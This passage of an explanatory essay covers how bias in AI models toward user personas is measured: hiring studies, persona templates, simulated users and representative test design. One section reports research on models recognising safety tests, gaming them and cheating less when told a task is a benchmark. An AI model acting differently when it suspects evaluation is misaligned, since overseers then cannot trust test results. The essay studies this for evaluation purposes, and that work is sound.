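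With the Meta prompt, every model favored Black candidates. Most also favored women, usually by a smaller margin. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text caused these gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted the passages. The models favored the same groups for a job at Palantir in Texas.

The acceptance rates suggest another explanation. A model that accepts 95% of candidates has little room to treat groups differently, as was true of the Swiss survey respondents who accepted every applicant. The Meta prompt made the models stricter, so more candidates were borderline. But strictness can't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 79% of candidates on the basic prompt with one instruction and 82% on the Meta prompt with another, yet the gap was 0.5 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

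The experiment also had no prompt with an equal amount of irrelevant text, so we can't tell whether the gaps grew because the prompt was more realistic or longer, or because of something particular in the company descriptions.

Other changes to the task had effects that were hard to predict. When the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering the Meta prompt, Gemini's gap fell from 8.4 points to almost zero. GPT-4o still had a gap of 3.9 points, so Karvonen and Marks overstate the result when they say that reasoning eliminated the bias. They then told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Gemini's gap rose back to 7.4 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 2.4 to 7.8, and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.

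Even two realistic prompts can give different results. With a description of General Motors and the top-10% instruction, but no written reasoning, Gemma 2 27B had a gap of 5.3 points and Mistral had a gap of 5.7. With the Meta prompt, Mistral's gap was more than five times as large as Gemma's. An employer who wants to know how a model will treat its applicants would have to test the model with the employer's own prompt.

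### What the fixes left unsolved

No anti-bias instruction worked reliably on the Meta prompt. One explicitly warned against both favoring historically disadvantaged groups and discriminating against them. With that instruction, Mistral still had a gap of 4.1 points, the smallest of its four gaps, but Gemini had a gap of 10.8 points.

The models' explanations did not reveal the influence of the name either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé, and its stated reasons for rejecting Baker included a lack of experience at a modern technology company.

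The most successful fix changed the model's internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity while the model read simple scenarios about Black and White people, and about men and women. They used the average difference in activity between the two groups in each pair as a direction corresponding to race or gender. During the hiring test, they moved the activity to the midpoint along each direction, so that it no longer distinguished the groups in this way. The average gaps fell below 2.5 points, even though the directions came from much simpler prompts than those in the hiring test.

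This fix also has limits. It requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers tried it only on the four models that anyone can download. With one instruction, Gemma 3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points. It also lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, and its acceptance rate on the Meta prompt rose from 53% to 67%, which an employer might not want. For a chatbot, a user's sex can be relevant to medical advice, so removing it from the model's internal activity could make the answers more equal but less safe.

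### Do short bias tests predict bias in longer tasks?

Before chatbots became popular, researchers knew that small changes to a test could alter bias scores. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues reworded templates without changing their meaning. Depending on the task, the measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2023), Nikil Selvam and colleagues made similarly harmless edits to two bias benchmarks and found that the edits could change which model looked least biased. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest.

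In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short tests of gender stereotypes with writing tasks that people might give a chatbot. One short test used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked whom "he" referred to. Another gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measured how likely the next word was to be male or female. In the writing tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of fictional product users, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. The tasks covered 40 occupations.

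Lum and colleagues used three measures of bias. For each occupation, they took the share of texts about men minus the share about women. If 80% of a model's stories about plumbers and 10% of its stories about nurses are about men, the differences are 0.6 and −0.8. Their average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.7, which the researchers call neutrality (0 is neutral). Their average with the sign is −0.1, which they call skew. The third measure is how much more often the texts follow the stereotype than go against it, which is also 0.7 here. The same stories can therefore make a model look almost unbiased on one measure and heavily biased on another.

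The short tests did not identify the least biased model for the writing tasks. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one had the least bias on every short test. But it had the least bias in only two of the nine combinations of writing task and measure, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. The results for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar.

Seven models are too few to show that short tests have no predictive value. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so the main problem may be that bias in one task is a poor predictor of bias in another, rather than that short tests are artificial. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the prompts for the realistic tasks themselves instead of collecting them from users.

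### Prompts built from real requests

*IssueBench* (2025), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, bases its prompts on real chatbot conversations. The researchers searched records of these conversations for requests to write about political issues. They separated each request into a template, such as "write a blog about", and an issue, such as AI regulation. They then combined about 3,900 templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a favorable and an unfavorable version, to make 2.49 million prompts. The test measures the stance of the model's text on each issue.

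This is a hybrid of systematic and representative design. The wording and the issues come from real users, but every template appears with every issue equally often, and some of these combinations must be rare in real use. An evaluator could correct for this by giving common combinations more weight.

IssueBench has no user personas, but running each request with and without a line about the user would bring it close to the mixed design described earlier.

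### Free and forced answers

A realistic request can still produce an unrealistic result if the model has to answer in an unnatural format. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) studied this with a popular political quiz that asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 statements. Researchers had often given language models the quiz with an instruction that forced them to choose an option. The models gave substantially different answers when they were free not to choose, and the answers also depended on how the instruction was worded. The results changed again when the models could respond in their own words.

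A forced choice also hides other differences in how a model treats users. A chatbot might ask a 70-year-old with unexplained weight loss more questions than a 20-year-old, or explain the risks more fully, but a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show either difference. Free answers are harder to score, though, and a second model used to score them may be biased too. It helps if the scorer doesn't see the persona, unless the right answer depends on it, as it did for the user who had had intestinal surgery.

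### Can models recognize a test?

Artificial prompts may also cause problems because models recognize them as tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which were tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, and most persona tests are more like ordinary chats.

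Newer models seem to consider often whether they are being tested, at least in safety tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs in one of AISI's tests. This doesn't necessarily mean that it can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often in real conversations.

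*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by the laboratory Neo Research that Chinese models, whose weights researchers can often download, went from almost no awareness of tests to near the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can recognize tests.

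A model might recognize a test without mentioning it in its output, so some researchers compare its internal activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on prompts that look like normal use, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the result depends heavily on how the researcher words the two kinds of prompt. Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings on four sizes of the same model. With 21 pairs, larger models appeared more aware of tests, and with the other 15 they appeared less aware. Adding more wordings made the comparison considerably more reliable, while adding more test questions did little. The models were small, with at most seven billion parameters, but persona templates have the same problem with wording.

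### Does recognition change how models treat users?

Some evidence shows that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative.

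Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 are consistent with this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the test transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

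It is not obvious whether a more realistic task makes models perform better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

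This matters for persona tests because a line such as "User is a Black male" can reveal what the test is for, and a model may adjust its answer accordingly.

The same explanation is harder to apply to the hiring results. The Meta prompt looks less like a test, but both versions contained an instruction against discrimination, which made the subject clear either way. Karvonen and Marks mention that a model's answers alone may not reveal whether it is fair or only behaving well because it is being evaluated, but they did not test this.

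None of these studies measured whether recognizing a test changes how a model treats different user personas. Evidence that models notice tests, or that noticing changes their behavior in general, doesn't answer this question. Suppose a model recommends a doctor to 60% of Black users and 65% of White users, and these figures rise to 70% and 75% when it suspects a test. Its behavior has changed, but the gap is still five points. If the figures rise to 74% and 75% instead, the gap shrinks to one point, and the test would miss most of it.

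An experiment could settle this by varying both the persona and what the model is told about the test. Researchers would pair each request with different personas and either not mention a test, state that the request is a test, or state that it is a test of fairness. They would then measure how much the gap between personas changes across these three versions. They would also need to check how often the persona line alone makes a model suspect a test, because being told about a test may not have the same effect as guessing.

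## Can language models write or play realistic users?

If a template has too little detail, an evaluator can use a language model to add more. The model can write a full profile of the user, with a job, a family and hobbies, or write earlier conversations for that user to place before the test question. It can also play the user over several turns, responding to the chatbot under test. All three methods cost much less than recruiting people, and none exposes anyone's private conversations.

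The results are usually fluent and full of detail, but they may not match the real users.

### What models write about people

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, including their values, their skills and their average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as fictional people with matching demographics. The shortest of the four prompts gave only the person's race. Others added age and gender, and the fullest also gave occupation, nationality and relationship status. Using every prompt with every model for each participant produced 1,512 personas.

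The participants mostly used everyday words such as "people", "work" and "day", whatever their race. The models' texts differed much more by race. Compared with the White personas, the Black ones stood out for words such as "Atlanta", "resilience" and "jazz", the Hispanic ones for "abuela" and "salsa", and the Asian ones for "immigrant" and "kimchi". The real Black participants stood out for words such as "analytical", "career" and "tech". The models' texts were also more cheerful. On a scale from −1 to 1, sentiment averaged 0.81 for the Hispanic personas and 0.48 for the Hispanic participants.

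More demographic detail helped only partly. One of the study's scores compares the variety of texts within a racial group with their variety overall, and a high score suggests that race determines much of the content. People scored 0.105. The models scored 0.453 when the prompt gave only race and 0.314 when it gave the full profile, still three times the human score.

Some of this difference comes from the setup. The prompt told the model its race ("You are a 32-year-old Black woman"), while the survey asked people to describe themselves. A person who had just read such a sentence might also write more about race. *Marked Personas* (2023) is more convincing on this point because it compared people's and models' responses to the same prompts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still produced more stereotypes than people did. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models often stereotyped nonbinary,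 Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas in particular, but that the amount depended heavily on how the prompt introduced the group and assigned the role.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not use their personas to test a chatbot, so we can only infer how such a test would go wrong. In terms of Brunswik's lens, a model that writes a persona chooses cues it associates with a group, and these may have little validity among real members of the group. A second model trained on similar text probably shares the associations. GPT-5.2 almost never recognized Black users from their real conversations, but a profile full of references to heritage and jazz would presumably make recognition much easier. The test would then be more like one that gives the model an explicit label than one that gives it a real user's history.

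Asking people whether a persona looks realistic doesn't solve the problem. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants could tell ten AI-written personas from ten written by human-computer interaction researchers. They found the AI-written ones clearer and more informative, but also more stereotypical and too positive. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), by contrast, annotators compared model-enriched personas with profiles that real participants had supplied for the PRISM dataset, and 93% found the enriched ones more realistic. Real people's survey descriptions of themselves can be brief and dull, so readers may take a well-rounded character for the more authentic one.

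Researchers have studied model-written conversations less. Weeber and colleagues compared six cues and found that these conversations and names in the user's message moved the models' answers furthest from those given without a persona. They suggest this is because such contexts are unusual for models. But the human and model-written conversations came from different datasets, so a difference in topics could also explain the result. In the study of students' chat histories, random synthetic conversations also made some models more sycophantic, which is another reason to compare a synthetic history with a real one before relying on it.

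### Plausible people, implausible crowds

A set of personas can misrepresent a population even if each persona is plausible. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four models to "Generate a profile for" a worker in each of 41 US occupations. Three of the models wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. The researchers compared the profiles with official labor statistics.

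In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. GPT-4 gave more than 90% of the profiles the same gender in 31 of the 41 occupations. Gender varied more in Gemini 2.5's profiles, but still less than in the real workforce.

The models sometimes reversed the real gender majority in an occupation. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the statistics. Across all occupations and models, White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

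A Hispanic housekeeper and a female chef are both plausible people. The problem appears only when an evaluator treats thousands of such profiles as a population. The prompt did not ask for a representative sample, and each request was separate, so a model that always gives its single most likely answer will repeat the same demographics. Evaluators can avoid this for gender and race by assigning them in advance. The model would still choose the person's hobbies, neighborhood and worries, which could become concentrated in the same way, with no official statistics to reveal it.

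Another remedy is to build profiles from what real users have written. According to *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), purely synthetic profiles covered a narrow set of nationalities and demographic groups, while profiles based on real users' language were nearly as varied as PRISM's participants. This is an improvement, but the paper measures variety by entropy, which is highest when every nationality is equally common. That is unlikely to be true of any product's users, so higher entropy doesn't necessarily make the profiles more representative.

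### What a census-matched collection preserves

Some researchers generate the attributes statistically and use a language model only later, to act as the person. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, Persona 8B, a collection of 8.3 billion records. Each record has values for up to 1,290 attributes, such as age, region, risk tolerance and taste in food. The team has released about a million of the records, of which 599,847 draw on human sources such as surveys, biographies and product reviews, and 400,000 are synthetic.

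A collection like this tries to preserve three properties of a population:

- The share of people with each value of an attribute, such as the share aged 25 to 34.
- The correlations between attributes. The probability that a persona speaks good English, for example, depends on their region and first language.
- Rules about impossible combinations. No persona can have English as a first language and no knowledge of English.

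This is close to what Hammond called formal situational sampling, and it avoids the implausible combinations that a factorial design can produce, such as a retired 16-year-old. But no census covers 1,290 attributes. Li and colleagues took some of the probabilities from population statistics and others from their own design assumptions, and they warn that their sources don't provide a direct population estimate for every value.

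A product's users differ from the population of their country, so even personas that matched the population perfectly would not represent them. Suppose 20% of a country's adults are over 65, but only 5% of a chatbot's users are. A set of 1,000 personas matched to the census would include 200 people over 65, about four times as many as a random sample of 1,000 users. A company that knows its users' ages can correct the age mix by weighting the personas, but it would also have to know what its older users ask about, which a census does not record.

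It is harder to correct what simulated users disclose. In the donated ChatGPT histories from four countries, only about one message in 200 mentioned the user's age. An evaluator who pastes a whole record into the prompt gives the model hundreds of facts that a real user would leave out, in a form no user would write. To represent users, the collection would also need to specify which facts each person mentions, when, and in what words. Li and colleagues write that simulated surveys need a calibrated sample of the population, while simulated interactions must also capture "disclosure, correction, refusal, and abandonment".

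### Playing the customer

Researchers have tested whether models can reproduce such behavior in τ-bench, where an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A second model usually plays the customer. This model receives written instructions, such as which flight to book, and talks to the agent until the matter is settled. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

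The larger of two 2026 studies, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues), replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators. The people, in three separate groups, completed the same 165 tasks as the simulators, with the same agent. The table gives the results for GPT-4o as the customer, as shares of the customer's messages.

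| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to provide all the relevant details at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one would add an email address, an order number and a date. This makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

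Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover the customer's behavior, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent afterwards. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Models released since the study appeared in March 2026 may do better, but generally more capable models were not reliably more realistic as customers. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behavior scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

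Telling a simulator to act more like a person did not help either. On 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a persona prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They describe this as a small first experiment and don't rule out that a better prompt could help.

The comparison is also limited because the human participants were paid to act out customer problems, such as lost luggage or unwanted shoes, from instructions. Real customers might be less patient and leave out more, in which case the study understates the gap.

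### Whom does the simulated user resemble?

The second study matters more for persona tests because it compared groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers had graded the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They chose three tasks at each of six levels from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke AAVE. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty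 of the task.

The average gap between simulated and human success across the six levels of difficulty was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for both AAVE speakers and Indians, and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

The gaps are probably somewhat too large. As in the research on overconfidence, chance affects which tasks look hard, and this could explain part of the agent's 30.8% success rate with Americans on the tasks it had always failed in simulation. But this effect can't explain the difference between the dialect groups, since they had the same pool of tasks.

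An evaluation with only the simulated customer would have given a fair estimate of the agent's average success with one group but missed an 11-point disadvantage for the other. However, the simulated customer was generic. Seshadri and colleagues did not report how well a model would play an AAVE speaker if told to, and the evidence on written personas suggests that it might exaggerate.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A company that relied on the simulation might therefore work on how the agent carries out clear requests, when misunderstandings cause more of its customers' trouble.

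The choice of simulator also affected the results. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. An evaluator who saw only these two numbers might think the agent had improved.

Real users can also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested a personalized research assistant first on synthetic data and then with people. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, which included the profiles the system had inferred about them. Their complaints about the rest fell into nine groups, such as inferences that were accurate but unimportant. The earlier automatic metrics covered more than ten aspects of personalization but detected none of these nine problems.

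### Evidence in favor of synthetic profiles

The best evidence for synthetic profiles comes from Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into their own account and copied the answers back. The researchers sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API, first without user information and then with three substitutes for a real account: a random conversation from WildChat, WildChat material chosen for relevance to the question, and a written user profile.

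Real accounts produced much more varied answers than the bare API did. When asked to recommend companies, the bare API named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% for the real accounts. Of the three substitutes, the profiles came closest to the real accounts' variety on the nine recommendation questions and often exceeded it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that synthetic profiles are promising if researchers align their distribution with that of real users. Alignment matters because two sets of answers can be equally varied and have little in common. For example, if half of the real users receive car companies and half receive clothing companies, a set of profiles that produces banks and airlines in equal numbers matches the variety but none of the answers. Some of the variety in the real accounts may also have come from the apps' system prompts and other features. The profiles often produced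 too much variety, so they may exaggerate personalization, as explicit labels can.

### Following a persona and resembling a person

Current models are good at playing assigned personas. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. The model receives a profile with hundreds of attributes, then a task that never mentions the trait being tested. For example, a vegan persona has to order a meal from a restaurant's website, and a program checks the order for animal products. Other versions of a task use a questionnaire, a desktop app or a chat in which the other party tries to persuade the persona to eat salmon for one night.

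Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%. Models were less reliable when they had to pass all four versions of the same scenario. Six OpenAI models did so on between 37.9% and 64.3% of the 140 scenarios that existed in all four versions, though most of the failed scenarios failed in only one or two. Li and colleagues found similar adherence in a smaller test, where simulated users showed or correctly suppressed the assigned behavior in 91.5% of 400 trials.

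These scores measure how closely a model follows a description. Judging whether its behavior is realistic requires comparing it with what people of that description do, and people are less consistent than their profiles. Suppose that 70% of people who call themselves cautious with money choose the safer of two investments, and that 40% of other people do. A model that always follows its persona would choose the safer one 100% of the time for cautious personas and 0% for the others. It would score perfectly on adherence but exaggerate the difference between the groups from 30 percentage points to 100. A model that reproduced human behavior exactly would fail 30% of the tasks with cautious personas on the same test.

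Models do seem to err in this direction. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models' simulated survey answers with real ones in two subject areas. Demographic identity predicted attitudes far more strongly in the simulated answers than in the real ones, and this was also true of more capable models. The models' predictions for individuals were no more accurate than those of simple statistical methods, and were much less accurate on questions about cultural values. The survey personas were demographic, so the exaggeration may be smaller for a trait such as veganism, which directly describes what a person does.

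Simulated users must still adhere to their personas, since a simulated vegan who orders beef is no use for testing how a chatbot treats vegans. But developers have often stopped at adherence. For example, *PersonaEval* (2026) offers simulated users for testing surveys, chatbots and websites, but leaves the comparison with human data to future work.

A simulated patient is enough to prove that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, but an evaluator needs conversations with people to estimate how often real patients receive such advice. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold.

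## How is a representative set of user personas built?

The first step is to choose a question narrow enough to have one answer. Suppose a company runs a health-advice assistant for adults in the United States. The assistant remembers facts from earlier conversations, and the company wants to know whether the assistant recommends seeing a doctor less often to women than to men with the same symptoms. This company and its results are invented, but real data can guide most of its choices.

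The reference class could be all English requests from the past three months in which adults ask about their own symptoms. The estimand is then the average change, in percentage points, in how often the assistant recommends seeing a doctor when its input signals that the user is a woman instead of a man. This estimand is a statement effect averaged over real requests, so the average effect in use also depends on how often the assistant receives such a signal.

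Limiting the test to users' own symptoms leaves out most health conversations. Microsoft (2026) found that nearly one in five of more than 500,000 health conversations with its Copilot chatbot in January 2026 involved personal symptoms or conditions, while 40% sought general information. Users also ask on behalf of other people. Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) reports that people on phones were far more likely than people on computers to ask about specific symptoms, either their own or a family member's. If a persona is a mother asking about her son's fever, changing the persona's gender doesn't change the patient's, so the company should analyze such requests separately.

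### Choosing a source of conversations

The company can use its own logs. Outside researchers usually need a public dataset or volunteers who share their chats.

| Source | People | What prompted the conversations | User details | Access and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Anonymous visitors to a free chatbot | Their own purposes | Country and state | Public, with automatic removal of personal details |
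| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries | Broad instructions, free choice of topic | Detailed survey | Public, under pseudonyms |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid participants in five countries | Preset prompts and their own | Age, gender, ethnicity and others | Public |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | 1,252 paid donors in four countries | Their own purposes | Age, gender, country | Names and contact details removed before upload |
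| Company logs | The product's own users | Their own purposes | Account data, or guesses from names | Private, usually with only summaries published |

The requests in *WildChat* are real, but its users are unusual. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations by offering a chatbot without a login on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. In a sample of English conversations, 62% were requests for help with writing, and only 6% were factual questions. Automatic filters flagged over 10% of user messages as toxic. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that the way WildChat collects data may encourage people to use the chatbot for sensitive or forbidden tasks.

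Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat has far too many heavy users. Much of WildChat's later data consists of huge numbers of identically worded prompts for tasks such as translation, which hardly count as conversation. The researchers therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

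Even a large dataset can become small once an evaluator selects the relevant part. The expanded WildChat has 4.8 million conversations, but *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found only 37,845 from that country, on all subjects. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, filtered large chat datasets for health questions and kept about 11,000 conversations. These conversations would help the invented company because they include leading questions and messages that omit important facts, which a researcher writing neat test cases would probably leave out.

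PRISM has much better information about its users, but they were following a study's instructions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked each participant for two unguided conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. The unguided conversations were more often about cooking and travel, and the controversial ones about abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but this doesn't make their conversations typical. An evaluator who wants ordinary chats could start with the 3,113 unguided ones.

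Community Alignment has a median of 26 conversations per person, compared with PRISM's 6, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). However, about three-quarters of its English conversations began with one of 560 preset prompts. Shared prompts help researchers compare different people on the same topic, but they reveal little about what people would ask without a prompt. The paper calls its demographic subsets "balanced" rather than "representative" because they were matched only on age, gender and ethnicity.

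Donated histories come closest to ordinary use by people of known age and gender. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes the donations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan that Zaman and Hoque also used. The donors did small paid tasks online, and two-thirds were men. They were also willing to share their whole chat history, and someone with an embarrassing illness might not be willing to do that.

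Company logs avoid most of these problems, but a company may not know its users' demographics. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that published reports often infer demographics from names, and that outsiders cannot reanalyze the data.

Removing names does not make any of these sources anonymous. Zhao and colleagues replaced IP addresses with codes, but warn that researchers could still use the codes and browser details to link one person's conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that some WildChat users had shared sensitive information despite the anonymous format, and that WildChat's creators later had to remove more of it. The company should keep original medical conversations private and publish only rewritten cases.

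### Sampling whole users

A random sample of conversations overrepresents people who use a chatbot heavily. In the donated histories, the median user had 60 conversations, but a quarter had 15 or fewer and a quarter had 193 or more. Someone with 193 conversations is about 13 times as likely to appear in the sample as someone with 15. Such a sample is appropriate for estimating an average over requests, but not an average over people.

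Hicke and Tomlinson dealt with this by sampling users first. They took about 250 people for each number of days of Copilot use from 1 to 49, and another 250 who had used it on 50 days or more, then kept all of each person's conversations from the study period. This gave them enough heavy users, who wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks. The invented company could do the same and then weight each user by the number of symptom questions they ask.

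Sampling whole users also keeps together things that belong together, such as a person's age, illnesses, vocabulary and willingness to talk about them. For each user, the company should record:

- which personal facts they disclose
- how they disclose them, for example by stating their gender or by mentioning a husband
- when they disclose them, relative to the symptom question
- whether the assistant would still have the fact when answering.

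If a user mentioned in March that she was a nurse and asked about headaches in May, the persona for the May conversation should include her job only if the assistant had saved it to memory.

When privacy rules out using the original text, the company can build profiles with the same statistical properties, which Hammond called formal situational sampling. A simple way is to copy each real user's combination of attributes (age group, type of symptom, message length and facts disclosed) and write new messages to fit it. Drawing each attribute separately would lose the correlations between them, such as any tendency for older users to write longer messages. A very unusual combination could still identify someone, so the company may have to use broader categories. If a language model writes the new messages, someone should check them against real ones for stereotypes and extra detail.

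### Real requests with different names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a hybrid of representative and systematic design. The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and generated new answers as if the users had different first names. The requests came from real use, and the researchers controlled only the name. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

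The model received the name through one of two existing ChatGPT features, either memory, where the most common single entry was the user's name, or Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. The names suggested women or men, and Asian, Black, Hispanic or White users. For each prompt, the researchers drew two names at random from each group they were comparing.

The researchers sorted prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or identifying medical symptoms, and kept up to 20,000 prompts per task. These tasks covered only about 30% of all prompts, so they also set aside a random sample of 100,000 prompts to measure overall rates. This let them study uncommon tasks in detail without treating them as typical.

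GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Answers also vary by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of stereotypes in the opposite direction. Suppose a user asks for project ideas, and the model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another 25% the reverse, so the net rate is correctly zero.

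On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and the other models stayed below 1%. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and found stereotype rates roughly 3 to 12 times higher.

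Names in memory produced about twice as many stereotypes as names in Custom Instructions, although the same tasks had high stereotype rates with both. One reason may be that the message introducing Custom Instructions described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests.

At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. If those chats were similar to the rest, the average effect across all chats was below 0.1% × 0.15 = 0.015%, or 15 in 100,000 answers.

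The results for race are less certain than those for gender because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less with human ratings. Their correlation with average human ratings was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The design measures only the response to a name. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any bias caused by differences in writing style or topic, so the total gap between groups could be larger. Outsiders can't check the private prompts, but the team published the system messages that other researchers need to repeat the Custom Instructions test.

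### Changing only one attribute

The health company can use the same design, but should include the memories and earlier messages that the assistant would normally receive. For each request, it creates one version that suggests the user is a woman and one that suggests the user is a man.

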